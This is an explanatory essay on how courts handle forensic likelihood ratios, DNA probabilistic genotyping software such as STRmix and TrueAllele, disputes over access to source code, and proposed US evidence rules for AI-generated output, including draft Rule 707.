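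Some laboratories avoid the problem by setting a threshold and reporting a match above it. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, object that this discards information and leads to opposite reports for two nearly identical scores on either side of the threshold. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) shows how to calculate likelihood ratios for such reports from studies of examiners' performance, but warns against treating these ratios as thorough assessments of a specific case.

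Developers of speaker-recognition systems commonly test their ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

Each pair adds a penalty, which is small when the ratio points strongly in the right direction and large when it points strongly in the wrong one. Four invented pairs show how it works:

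| True answer | Reported ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 15 | 0.09 |
| Same source | 3 | 0.42 |
| Different source | 1/7 | 0.19 |
| Different source | 1 | 1.00 |

The averages are about 0.25 for the same-source pairs and 0.60 for the different-source pairs, so the cost is 0.43. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a cost of 1. If the last ratio were 1,023 instead of 1, its penalty would be 10 and the cost would rise to 2.7. A court would then do better to ignore the system. Multiplying all four original ratios by 100 has nearly the same effect. The system would still rank both same-source pairs above both different-source pairs, so a test that checks only ranking would not detect the exaggeration.

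A low cost is an average over the test pairs, so it is of little use to a defendant if those pairs were studio recordings and the disputed voice comes from a noisy phone call. Lund and Iyer describe the choice of reference comparisons as subjective and influential, so that choice is a natural target for cross-examination.

### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer's main objection is that Bayes' rule covers how a person combines their own prior odds with their own likelihood ratio, so it doesn't justify a juror multiplying their prior odds by somebody else's ratio. NIST, the US standards institute where both statisticians work, illustrates the difficulty with two experts who reason correctly and arrive at ratios of 50 and 500. A juror with prior odds of 1 to 100 would get a probability of 33% from the first ratio and 83% from the second.

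Lund and Iyer want experts who report a likelihood ratio to show how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions. The analyst states a test that any acceptable model has to pass, then calculates the ratio under as many passing models as possible, starting with strict assumptions and then loosening them. Lund and Iyer call the ordered sets of assumptions a lattice and the resulting ranges of ratios an uncertainty pyramid.

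Lund and Iyer's example compares glass from a broken window with fragments found on a suspect, by how strongly each bends light. They used 2,269 samples to estimate how windows differ from one another, and 49 measurements from a single pane to estimate how much one window varies. Textbooks assume that measurements within a window follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Many other curves fit the 49 measurements acceptably, and the likelihood ratio changed substantially depending on which curve was used. Lund and Iyer admit that an analyst might find one of their models unrealistic, but they included it because dropping models after stating the test for acceptable ones would change that test. They expect the ranges of likelihood ratios to be narrowest for good DNA samples from one or a few people.

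Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the main objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must assign their own ratios, and say that nobody has ever recommended anything else. Jurors hear the expert's explanation and the cross-examination, then accept, reject or adapt the expert's figure. Gittelson and colleagues add that there is no "true" ratio from which that figure could differ, because a ratio describes a state of knowledge. They consider it good practice to test a figure against other assumptions, and say that courts already explore the choice of assumptions.

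Cuellar recommends borrowing the expert's ratio, so the claim that nobody recommends it is wrong today. Gittelson and colleagues also give no figures for how often experts present alternative assumptions. Good's argument does not answer Lund and Iyer, because it shows how to combine x and y once somebody has chosen them, but not whose x and y a juror should use.

Lund and Iyer's later paper, *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), explains how jurors could form their own ratios. The juror treats the expert's statement as the finding and compares how often this expert or program makes such statements when each hypothesis is true. Suppose a program reports a ratio of 1 million, and in tests it reported at least that much for 950 of 1,000 same-source pairs and for 2 of 10,000 different-source pairs. The juror's ratio is then 0.95/0.0002, or 4,750.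 A defendant can use this method to challenge a ratio from a neural network that nobody can interpret, but only with access to the test results.

### One number or a range

Statisticians who accept likelihood ratios still disagree about whether to put an interval on them. Suppose one laboratory has found a type of fibre in 1 of 98 reference samples, and another has found it in 199 of 9,998. If both start by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, their average estimates are (1 + 1)/(98 + 2) and (199 + 1)/(9,998 + 2), which both equal 2%, so each reports a ratio of 50. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 18 to 410 for the small survey, and from about 44 to 58 for the large one.

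In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue that the expert should give the court a single value for the likelihood ratio. Their *Rejoinder* (2016) stresses that the ratio's denominator already expresses uncertainty, so an interval would express uncertainty about uncertainty. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) accepts the likelihood ratio framework but disagrees with them on this point.

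Each side is right for a different purpose. A juror who accepts the laboratory's model should multiply the prior odds by 50 in both cases, since only the average enters the calculation. A defendant deciding whether to pay for another survey needs the interval, because new samples could easily change the first laboratory's figure but would hardly change the second's. Neither interval shows how the figure would change under a different model, which is Lund and Iyer's concern.

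Trained systems raise the same issue, because their ratios vary with the training data. Biedermann (2016) replies that a probability completely describes what someone knows at a given time, and that new data then update it. This makes sense for a person but is less convincing for two versions of a program trained on different recordings, because a defendant can reasonably ask why the laboratory used the version that gave the higher ratio.

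### R v T and verbal scales

The English Court of Appeal considered likelihood ratios in *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving shoeprints. The examiner had multiplied ratios for features such as sole pattern and size to get a combined ratio of about 100, but told the jury only that the evidence gave moderate support. The court quashed the conviction. It held that examiners should not use this formula for footwear, because the data were too unreliable to show how common a particular shoe is. It also criticised the examiner for leaving the calculation out of the report.

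Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an infamous example of misunderstanding likelihood ratios. Sallavaci criticises the court for preferring the phrase "could have", but praises its interest in how the expert reached the figure. Both of Sallavaci's points seem right. Any shoe with the same sole "could have" made the print, so jurors can't judge the strength of the evidence from that phrase, and a defendant can't contest a calculation that the report doesn't show.

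Examiners often replace the number with words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes uses a scale like this one:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

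The cut-offs are arbitrary, and other scales use different ones. A juror can't multiply prior odds by "very strong", and the phrase may mislead when the prior odds are very low, as they can be after a database search. Under the network's guideline, experts should decide on a number before choosing the words, so that they at least consider both hypotheses.

ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, now covers these matters in its parts on interpretation and reporting, both dated 2025. According to Morrison and colleagues, the interpretation part supports verbal expressions, and the reporting part recommends showing the whole scale alongside the chosen phrase. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

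### The presumption of innocence

Some critics want courts to exclude likelihood ratios altogether. Sallavaci quotes their argument that the calculation assumes the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, and that Bayes' rule requires jurors to start with some probability of guilt. They say the presumption of innocence requires jurors to start from zero instead.

Sallavaci replies that the denominator assumes the opposite, and that having one's DNA in a mixture does not make one guilty. A prior of zero would also make trials pointless, since zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Before jurors hear the evidence, the presumption of innocence instead requires them to treat the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than anyone else in the relevant population. In a town of 10,000 possible culprits, that means a probability of 1 in 10,000.

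This is a good answer, but Sallavaci also writes that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial. That would mean prior odds of 1 to 1, at which the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds, so the prosecutor's fallacy gives the right result. Only the population-based starting point protects the defendant from the fallacy. Sallavaci's recommendation that judges warn juries about the fallacy is easier to accept.

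### What jurors make of the number

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how well people understand likelihood ratios. In many of the experiments, participants first estimate the odds that a suspect is guilty or is the source of a trace, then read or hear the expert's evidence and estimate the odds again. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, which is the ratio the participant actually used.

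Participants usually gave the evidence far too little weight by this measure. A reported ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio below ten, whether the expert used a ratio, a random-match probability such as "1 in 1 million", or words. Participants also seemed to divide ratios into small and large. In one experiment, they responded about equally to ratios of 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. The reviewers suggest responses may jump somewhere between 100 and 450.

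Part of this discounting may be reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of 1,000 cases, a stated ratio of 1 million should be treated as just under 1,000. Thompson and colleagues (2025), one of the teams covered by the review, found that participants with a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight. The review's measure treats any departure from the expert's figure as an error, although Lund and Iyer think jurors should form their own figure. Even so, an effective ratio below ten would imply false matches in about a tenth of cases or more, so distrust probably doesn't explain all of the discounting.

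Estimates of how many people commit the prosecutor's fallacy depend heavily on the method. Thompson and colleagues showed participants video testimony and asked for their odds before and after. The answers fitted the fallacy for 17% of those who received no explanation of likelihood ratios and 13% of those who did. The explanation did little to help people update correctly either. Excluding those who started from even odds, 7 of 232 participants did so with an explanation and 2 of 272 without one. In another experiment, people read a statement of the fallacy, and 93% of those who had seen numerical ratios failed to reject it, though they may just have recognised familiar wording.

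Words cause a different mistake, in which people take weak support for a hypothesis as evidence against it. In one experiment, 64% of participants did this when they saw only the phrase, 32% when they also saw the whole scale, and 13% when they saw a number. This result supports ISO's advice to show the scale, but it also supports giving the number.

The reviewers conclude that existing research doesn't show which format is best. Most of the experiments used written materials, several asked about guilt when the ratio concerned only the source of a trace, and none tested a verbal likelihood ratio such as "much more probable if he left it than if someone else did". Many also asked for probabilities as numbers from 0 to 100. A participant who uses whole numbers and avoids 0 and 100 can move at most from 1% to 99%, an effective ratio of 9,801, and so cannot show a correct response to a ratio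 of 1 million. The reviewers recommend asking for odds instead, and using cases with prior odds well below even, so that researchers can distinguish correct updating from the prosecutor's fallacy.

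## How well has DNA software stood up to examination by the other side?

The likelihood ratio that a jury hears for a DNA mixture usually comes from a probabilistic genotyping program. Defendants have challenged one of these programs, TrueAllele, for more than fifteen years. They have often been able to question its settings and test results, but courts have rarely let them see its source code.

### From peaks to a ratio

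A laboratory copies the DNA at about twenty places on the genome, called loci, where people commonly differ. At each locus a person has two versions, or alleles, one from each parent. An instrument displays each allele as a peak. The peak's height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), rises with the amount of DNA. More than two peaks at a locus suggest more than one contributor.

People make several choices before the program calculates anything. The laboratory sets an analytical threshold, the height below which it ignores peaks. When New York City's medical examiner's office validated a version of STRmix, it used thresholds from 85 to 160 relative fluorescence units, depending on the colour of the dye. A lower threshold keeps more real alleles from people who left little DNA, but it also lets in more noise. The analyst then removes artefacts, false peaks that the testing process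 creates, and estimates how many people contributed. Counting peaks gives only a minimum, since contributors may share alleles.

The program then calculates how probable the observed peaks would be for each combination of genotypes (pairs of alleles) that this number of people could have. That probability depends on how much DNA each person left, how degraded it is, and the chance of dropout, in which a contributor's allele produces no visible peak. Nobody knows these quantities, so STRmix and TrueAllele use a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a guess, proposes a random change, and tends to keep changes that explain the peaks better. After many thousands of steps, it weights each combination by how well it explained the peaks. Two runs on the same data can give slightly different ratios because the steps are random.

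Population frequencies come in last. Suppose, to simplify, that one person left a trace of DNA and the only peak at a locus is allele 12, which has a frequency of 10%. With invented probabilities for the peak, the calculation is:

| Genotype | Share of population | Probability of the observed peak | Ratio for a suspect with this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of allele 12 | 1% | 0.6 | 25 |
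| One copy, other allele dropped out | 18% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| No copy, stray DNA made the peak | 81% | 0.0005 | 1/49 |

Multiplying the two middle columns and adding the results gives 0.0244, the probability of the peak if a random person left the DNA. Dividing each row's probability by 0.0244 gives the ratio. If the model made dropout three times as likely, so that 0.1 became 0.3, the ratio for a suspect with two copies would fall from 25 to 10. The program calculates a ratio this way at every locus and multiplies the ratios together, so small differences at each locus can produce a very large difference in the final ratio.

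*When algorithms testify* notes that the analyst still oversees the important decisions. A defendant can therefore dispute the threshold or the number of contributors by questioning the analyst. The dropout model is harder to dispute because it is part of the software.

### One bag, two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in California in which experts used STRmix and TrueAllele to analyse DNA from the same plastic bag. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the bag. TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million for the same hypothesis, depending on which population supplied the allele frequencies. If the odds were even before the test, STRmix's result implies a 4% chance that he contributed DNA, while TrueAllele's results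 imply a chance of less than one in a million.

Both results helped the defendant, so the prosecution, advised by Thompson, asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge held a hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

The programs' results differ by a factor of at least 50,000. An average difference of 1.7-fold at each of 21 loci is enough to produce that gap. Thompson examined each locus and traced the gap to differences in the models, the analytical thresholds and the estimated share of DNA from each contributor. He also attributed part of it to a procedure that TrueAllele uses to assign ratios at some loci, which he calls ad hoc. In his view, such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". He recommends rerunning low-level mixtures with other thresholds and, in cases like this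 one, assuming a third contributor.

Both replies came from people with a stake in one of the programs. Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, defends it with Butt and Wilson in their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who include developers of STRmix, replied in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. Both teams say the programs gave different answers mainly because they received different data. With a threshold of 40 rfu, STRmix had 24 peaks from 14 loci. TrueAllele doesn't need such a threshold and used 210 peaks, ten at each of 21 loci.

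To test this explanation, each team ran STRmix again at other settings. Perlin and colleagues treated the sample as a two-person mixture, and Kalafut and colleagues tried both two and three people:

| Threshold | Contributors | Run by | Ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 2 | Perlin and colleagues | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu | 2 | Analyst in the case | 24 |
| 25 rfu | 2 | Kalafut and colleagues | 125,000 |
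| 25 rfu | 3 | Kalafut and colleagues | 20 |
| 20 rfu | 2 | Perlin and colleagues | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 2 | Perlin and colleagues | 4.8 million |
| 10 rfu | 3 | Kalafut and colleagues | 4 |

The replies are right about the input, since STRmix gives a figure within TrueAllele's range when it is run with peaks down to 10 rfu and two contributors. But the reruns also support Thompson, because the same program gave anything from about 3 to 30 million for one bag. Perlin and colleagues' conclusion that more data gave more information was true only up to a point, since the strongest result came from 38 peaks at 20 rfu, not from 54 at 10 rfu.

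The number of contributors matters about as much as the threshold. Kalafut and colleagues found no sign of a third person, even at 10 rfu, and say that adding one after an exclusion would look like shopping for a better ratio. They prefer to weight the possibilities:

LR = LR₂ × P(two contributors) + LR₃ × P(three contributors)

The likelihood ratios here compare contribution with non-contribution, so values below 1 favour the defendant. The probabilities for the number of contributors assume that he was not one of them. At 25 rfu, LR₂ (two contributors) is 0.000008 and LR₃ (three contributors) is 0.05. Kalafut and colleagues argue that the overall ratio must be near LR₂, because two contributors are far more probable. But a 1% chance of a third person would raise the ratio to about 0.0005, reducing the support for non-contribution from 125,000 to about 2,000. STRmix's function for an uncertain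 number of contributors gave about 17,000, which Kalafut and colleagues describe as close to the two-person result, though it is more than seven times weaker.

Their main objection to Thompson's advice is that rerunning a case can't show which answer is right. Thompson agrees that only samples with known contributors can do that. An analyst who varied the threshold and the number of contributors, and reported a best estimate and two bounds each time, would have 12 ratios to choose from. That is a good reason for laboratories to fix their settings in advance, but not for keeping the other side from learning how much the settings matter. If every laboratory had to report the same set of reruns for every low-level mixture, the analyst couldn't choose which ratios to report.

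Thompson also takes a wide disagreement between two programs as a sign that one or both may be untrustworthy. Kalafut and colleagues answer with an analogy from the forensic statistician Charles Berger, in which two weather forecasters disagree. The disagreement shows only that forecasts can differ, and we need each forecaster's record to know whom to believe. The analogy is sound because a well-calibrated forecaster with less information should often give a less extreme forecast, so ratios of 24 and 1.2 million could both come from well-calibrated programs. A court would need each program's record on samples as poor as this one.

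Perlin and colleagues reply that a validation study supports the procedure Thompson calls ad hoc, and that TrueAllele gave small probabilities to two genotypes where he thought it had given zero. Thompson seems to have the better case on reporting. The analyst reported the lower end of STRmix's range for the ratio. This is cautious when the ratio counts against a defendant, but when it is below 1, the lower end is the figure most favourable to the defendant. Kalafut and colleagues reply that they know of no guidance on the point and that STRmix doesn't show users the upper end. They give the ratio as 0.11, or 9 in favour of non-contribution. Thompson's figure is 24, perhaps because it uses the lower bound.

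### What the validation studies show

In *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case, the two programs differed on whether the evidence supported a match at all. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favor of the defendant's DNA being in scrapings from the victim's fingernails. Perlin wrote in an email that TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. Kalafut and colleagues suspect that the threshold again caused the difference. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

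PCAST's report of the same year called probabilistic genotyping a major improvement on earlier methods. But it found that published studies had established its validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It also called for more tests by scientists with no ties to the developers. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that 31 laboratories have since pooled their STRmix tests on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance across instruments, testing kits and mixture ratios.

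The DNA mixture in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) fell outside PCAST's limit. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a house where Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, was living. The gun carried DNA from three people, and the smallest contributor supplied 7% of it. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner being a contributor. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that STRmix satisfied the *Daubert* factors. On error rates, the court relied on a study that compared mixtures with about 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion for just under 1% of them, mostly with low ratios.

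That result is weaker evidence about a 7% contributor than it seems. In the allele 12 example, the average ratio for a random person is 1% × 25 + 18% × 4.1 + 81% × 1/49, which is 1. The average would still be 1 if the probabilities in the third column were badly wrong, because the program divides by their weighted sum. So at most 1 in 1,000 unrelated people can get a ratio of 1,000 or more, even if the program misjudges dropout. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists several large STRmix studies of non-contributors. Such studies can reveal faulty arithmetic or, if they use real people, unsuitable allele frequencies. To check the dropout model, a laboratory needs mixtures with known contributors, some of whom left as little DNA as the person in dispute.

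In its 2021 draft review of DNA mixtures, NIST said there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess reliability independently. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), kept this finding but shifted the emphasis to necessary details missing from the public validation data, such as the protocols and conditions of each test. Several laboratories had invited the NIST team to look at their studies privately. The team declined because people would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory and still couldn't check the studies themselves.

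The final review also drops the draft's aim of assessing reliability across the whole field. Its reason is that a DNA mixture has no single true likelihood ratio against which to measure a program's answer, so better public data would not have made that assessment possible. A laboratory can still test a program by checking whether its ratios are well calibrated over many known samples. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for saying whose DNA is in a mixture, provided that validation data from samples of similar complexity support its use in the particular case and that whoever assesses the result can see those data. They add that current proficiency tests for analysts mostly use easy samples, with one or two contributors and plenty of DNA.

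### The source code disputes

Defendants who wanted to examine the program itself have mostly failed. Martell Chubbs, whom TrueAllele linked to the 1977 murder, persuaded a California trial judge to order disclosure of the source code. An appeals court cancelled the order in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), holding that he had not shown a specific enough need for it. The court reasoned that he had less need of the code because his expert could explain TrueAllele's method from patents and published articles.

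A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It found that descriptions and validation studies could not show whether the code carried out the method correctly. Laboratories with a stake in the result had also done most of the testing. According to Cen and colleagues, law enforcement agencies or TrueAllele's seller, Cybergenetics, had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. Every study predated the version of TrueAllele used in the case. Eighteen other jurisdictions had admitted TrueAllele evidence, but the court called those rulings a "house of cards" because they relied on the same evidence from the developer.

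Pickett's lawyers could point to FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. Its code left out some loci, which no earlier validation study had revealed. The code became available only because a federal judge ordered its disclosure in another case in 2016. Leaving out a locus has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, so if the real ratio was 1/4, in the defendant's favour, the total comes out four times too high. An appendix by Cen and colleagues confuses FST with STRmix, a different program, but the audit of FST's code is not evidence of a fault in STRmix.

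Cybergenetics argued that its code was a trade secret that competitors could copy if it leaked. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets. A protective order can already limit who sees the code and how they use it, and defendants are seldom business rivals. Her argument answers most of the company's concern, though an expert who has studied the code could later work for a competitor.

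Confidentiality terms can also make access useless. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and no internet access. The expert would have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms ruled out any meaningful review and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

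*Pickett* is still an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Refusals were common whatever test for scientific evidence the court applied:

| Test for scientific evidence | Refused | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye*, state courts | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
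| Virginia's mixed test | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert*, state courts | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert*, federal courts | 0 | 1 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference. Four *Daubert* proceedings are too few to establish that, but they show that a test that explicitly includes error rates does not guarantee access. The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent rulings, and in each the defence pointed to errors that other people had already found by reviewing the code of comparable software.

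New York's highest court considered a related argument in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The defendant argued that without the code he could not confront his real accuser, the program. The majority held that cross-examining Perlin was enough, partly because analysts choose the settings and review the results. A concurring judge cited Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't" against this reasoning.

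A federal judge in Texas took another approach when Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly on the basis of scores from a company's secret model. The judge said that if secret scores could not satisfy due process, the right remedy was to stop using them for such decisions and leave the trade secrets intact. Criminal courts could give prosecutors the same choice between disclosing the code and doing without the evidence. But if this rule applied to both sides, it could also have kept out the TrueAllele result that helped the defendant in Thompson's case.

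### What can replace the code

Since one kind of access can sometimes replace another, Cen and colleagues want courts to ask what a party needs to prove, not whether it may have a particular item. They propose a test with three steps:

1. The court compares the two sides' access to the seven resources they hold unequally, from models and data to infrastructure. The request fails if the party could prove its point without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
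2. The court divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the party that must disclose. It does the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request fails if its ratio is lower than this baseline.
3. The disclosing party may offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or supervised testing, if it would serve equally well as proof and the ratio of benefit to risk is no worse.

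Dividing benefit by risk in the second step can give odd results. Suppose the baseline is the right to run test samples through a program, which has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, for a ratio of 10. If access to the source code has a benefit of $1 million and a risk of $500,000, its ratio is only 2 and the request fails, even though the benefit exceeds the risk by $500,000, compared with $180,000 for the baseline. A court would also struggle to put a dollar value on the benefit or the risk. The baseline assumes that the party seeking access is making a legal claim, whereas a defendant like Chubbs is only disputing the prosecution's evidence. Judges could adapt the test by asking what access he needs to reproduce the likelihood ratio.

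In disputes over other AI systems, courts already order some kinds of access and refuse others. In a lawsuit over nH Predict, a model that UnitedHealth used when deciding on care for elderly patients, the plaintiffs obtained documents about the model's design and use but not its data, rules or source code. In December 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to newspapers that accuse it of copyright infringement.

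Outcomes alone can expose a bad system. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS software accused people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. The state's auditor general reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Reviewers could discover this without reading the code, but they needed a way to establish the right answer in each case and access to thousands of cases, which no single claimant had.

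Access to source code isn't always enough to check a result. The Houston teachers' expert saw part of the code but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers and their students, so checking one score required data on all of them.

Code review is most useful for finding faults that tests are likely to miss. If a program mishandles 1 sample in 1,000, a validation study with 300 samples has about a 74% chance of never encountering the fault (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A programmer reading the code might notice the condition that triggers it. Reading the code can also show what changed between the version that researchers tested and the one used in the case. But only experiments can show how often alleles drop out of a sample with very little DNA.

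In Thompson's case, the two teams explained most of the gap between the programs' results without examining each other's code. They needed the laboratory's data, a copy of STRmix and people who knew how to use it. A defendant with the same data could also use EuroForMix, an open-source program. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes comparisons in which EuroForMix's ratios for mixtures were generally within a factor of ten of STRmix's. A much larger difference would not show which program was wrong, but it would give the defendant a specific reason to see the code. The court in *Chubbs* had found no such reason.

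## When will a court admit the output of an AI system?

In the DNA cases, the software's output usually reached the court through an expert, whom the defence could question and whose methods the judge could test. A party can also offer AI output without an expert. For example, a police officer might tell the jury that a face-recognition program picked out the defendant, or a company might file a program's report with a signed certificate and call no witness. When no expert testifies, American law does not clearly require anyone to show that the program is reliable.

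### The gap in the American rules

When an expert relies on an AI tool, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. For a face-recognition match, its four requirements might work like this:

| Requirement | What the judge might ask |
|---|---|
| The testimony will help the fact-finder | Does the match add anything to what jurors can see in the photographs? |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Was the image from the scene clear enough? |
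| It comes from reliable principles and methods | How often does the program pick the wrong person in tests? |
| It applies those methods reliably to the case | Did the analyst use the version and settings that the tests covered? |

State courts that follow *Frye* apply its test of general acceptance instead. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, a defence expert used AI software to sharpen a phone video of the shooting. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique.

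Expert testimony triggers both tests. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when the witness "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Nor is it clear that Rule 702 applies when a party uses Rule 902(13), which allows a written certificate instead of a witness to authenticate a computer record. Another rule bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but an officer who repeats what a program returned can say that the opinion isn't the officer's own.

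Rule 901(b)(9) does not fill the gap. It lets a party authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result", but the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does. Suppose a vendor's employee testifies that a program is right 99% of the time, while an independent test found 70%. A reasonable jury could believe the employee, so the output would meet Rule 901. Under Rule 702, the judge would have to decide which figure to believe.

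### Hearsay and confrontation

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal rules define the speaker as a person, so machine output is usually not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors answered with a Google Earth image showing a pin at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The appeals court held that a pin placed automatically by the program was not hearsay, and that concerns about malfunction belonged under the rules of authentication. By that reasoning, an objection that an AI system malfunctioned falls under Rule 901(b)(9), which sets a low standard.

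Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts force machine output into categories made for other things: hearsay, "real evidence" like a knife or a bloodstained shirt, or the method behind a human expert's opinion. None of these fits a face-recognition match well. Hearsay is a poor fit because no person made the statement. Jurors can look at a knife for themselves, but they can't see from a printout whether the match is right. And if an expert presents the match as a method, the jury may end up judging the expert's qualifications when the program did most of the analysis. Roth adds in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that cross-examination can't expose the flaws in what machines convey, and that the same is true of animals and absent speakers. A handler can describe how a drug-sniffing dog was trained, for example, but a lawyer can't question the dog.

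The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly to forensic analysts. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the Court held that the analysts had to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol result was on leave, so the prosecution had a colleague testify instead. The state argued that the analyst had only copied a number from a machine. The Court disagreed because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed and that the test followed the protocol, and a colleague couldn't answer questions about that work in the analyst's place.

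In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court blocked another way of avoiding the rule. It held that an expert may not present an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis for the expert's own opinion if those findings are testimonial, meaning roughly that somebody made them for use as evidence. Furman reports that lower courts are split on whether the expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them, and that most seem to think the expert may not.

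All three decisions protect the right to question a person about what that person did, but they help much less in challenging a program. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in *Bullcoming* that the case did not involve a machine's printout alone, and several appeals courts have held that raw machine data is not a witness's statement. A defendant may therefore be entitled to question the technician who uploaded a photograph, but the technician can't explain why the program ranked one face above another. New York's highest court accepted the developer of TrueAllele as a substitute, which is better than questioning a technician, though few developers will travel to every trial. Parties to civil cases do not have the right these decisions protect.

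### Draft Rule 707

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a draft of a new rule, Rule 707, for comment. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May 2026 meeting. It revised the text at that meeting.

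Both versions apply when a party offers an output without an expert, and the output would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. They differ in other ways:

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | Rule 702's four requirements | The same requirements, written out in full |
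| Supporting expert | Not specified | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not specified | Required, early enough for a fair opportunity to respond |

The revised rule would not apply to facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, which courts may accept without proof.

The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal statute. It covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. That is broad enough to include a thermostat, though a thermostat reading would rarely count as expert testimony. The definition may also be too narrow, because a likelihood ratio from a DNA program isn't obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision. A prosecutor could therefore argue that such a program falls outside the rule. The committee's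 explanatory note also describes AI as drawing inferences from data, which fits a likelihood ratio better, but the definition doesn't mention inferences. Adding the word would be simpler than leaving the point open to argument.

### What a judge would look for

The draft note lists things for judges to consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
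- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

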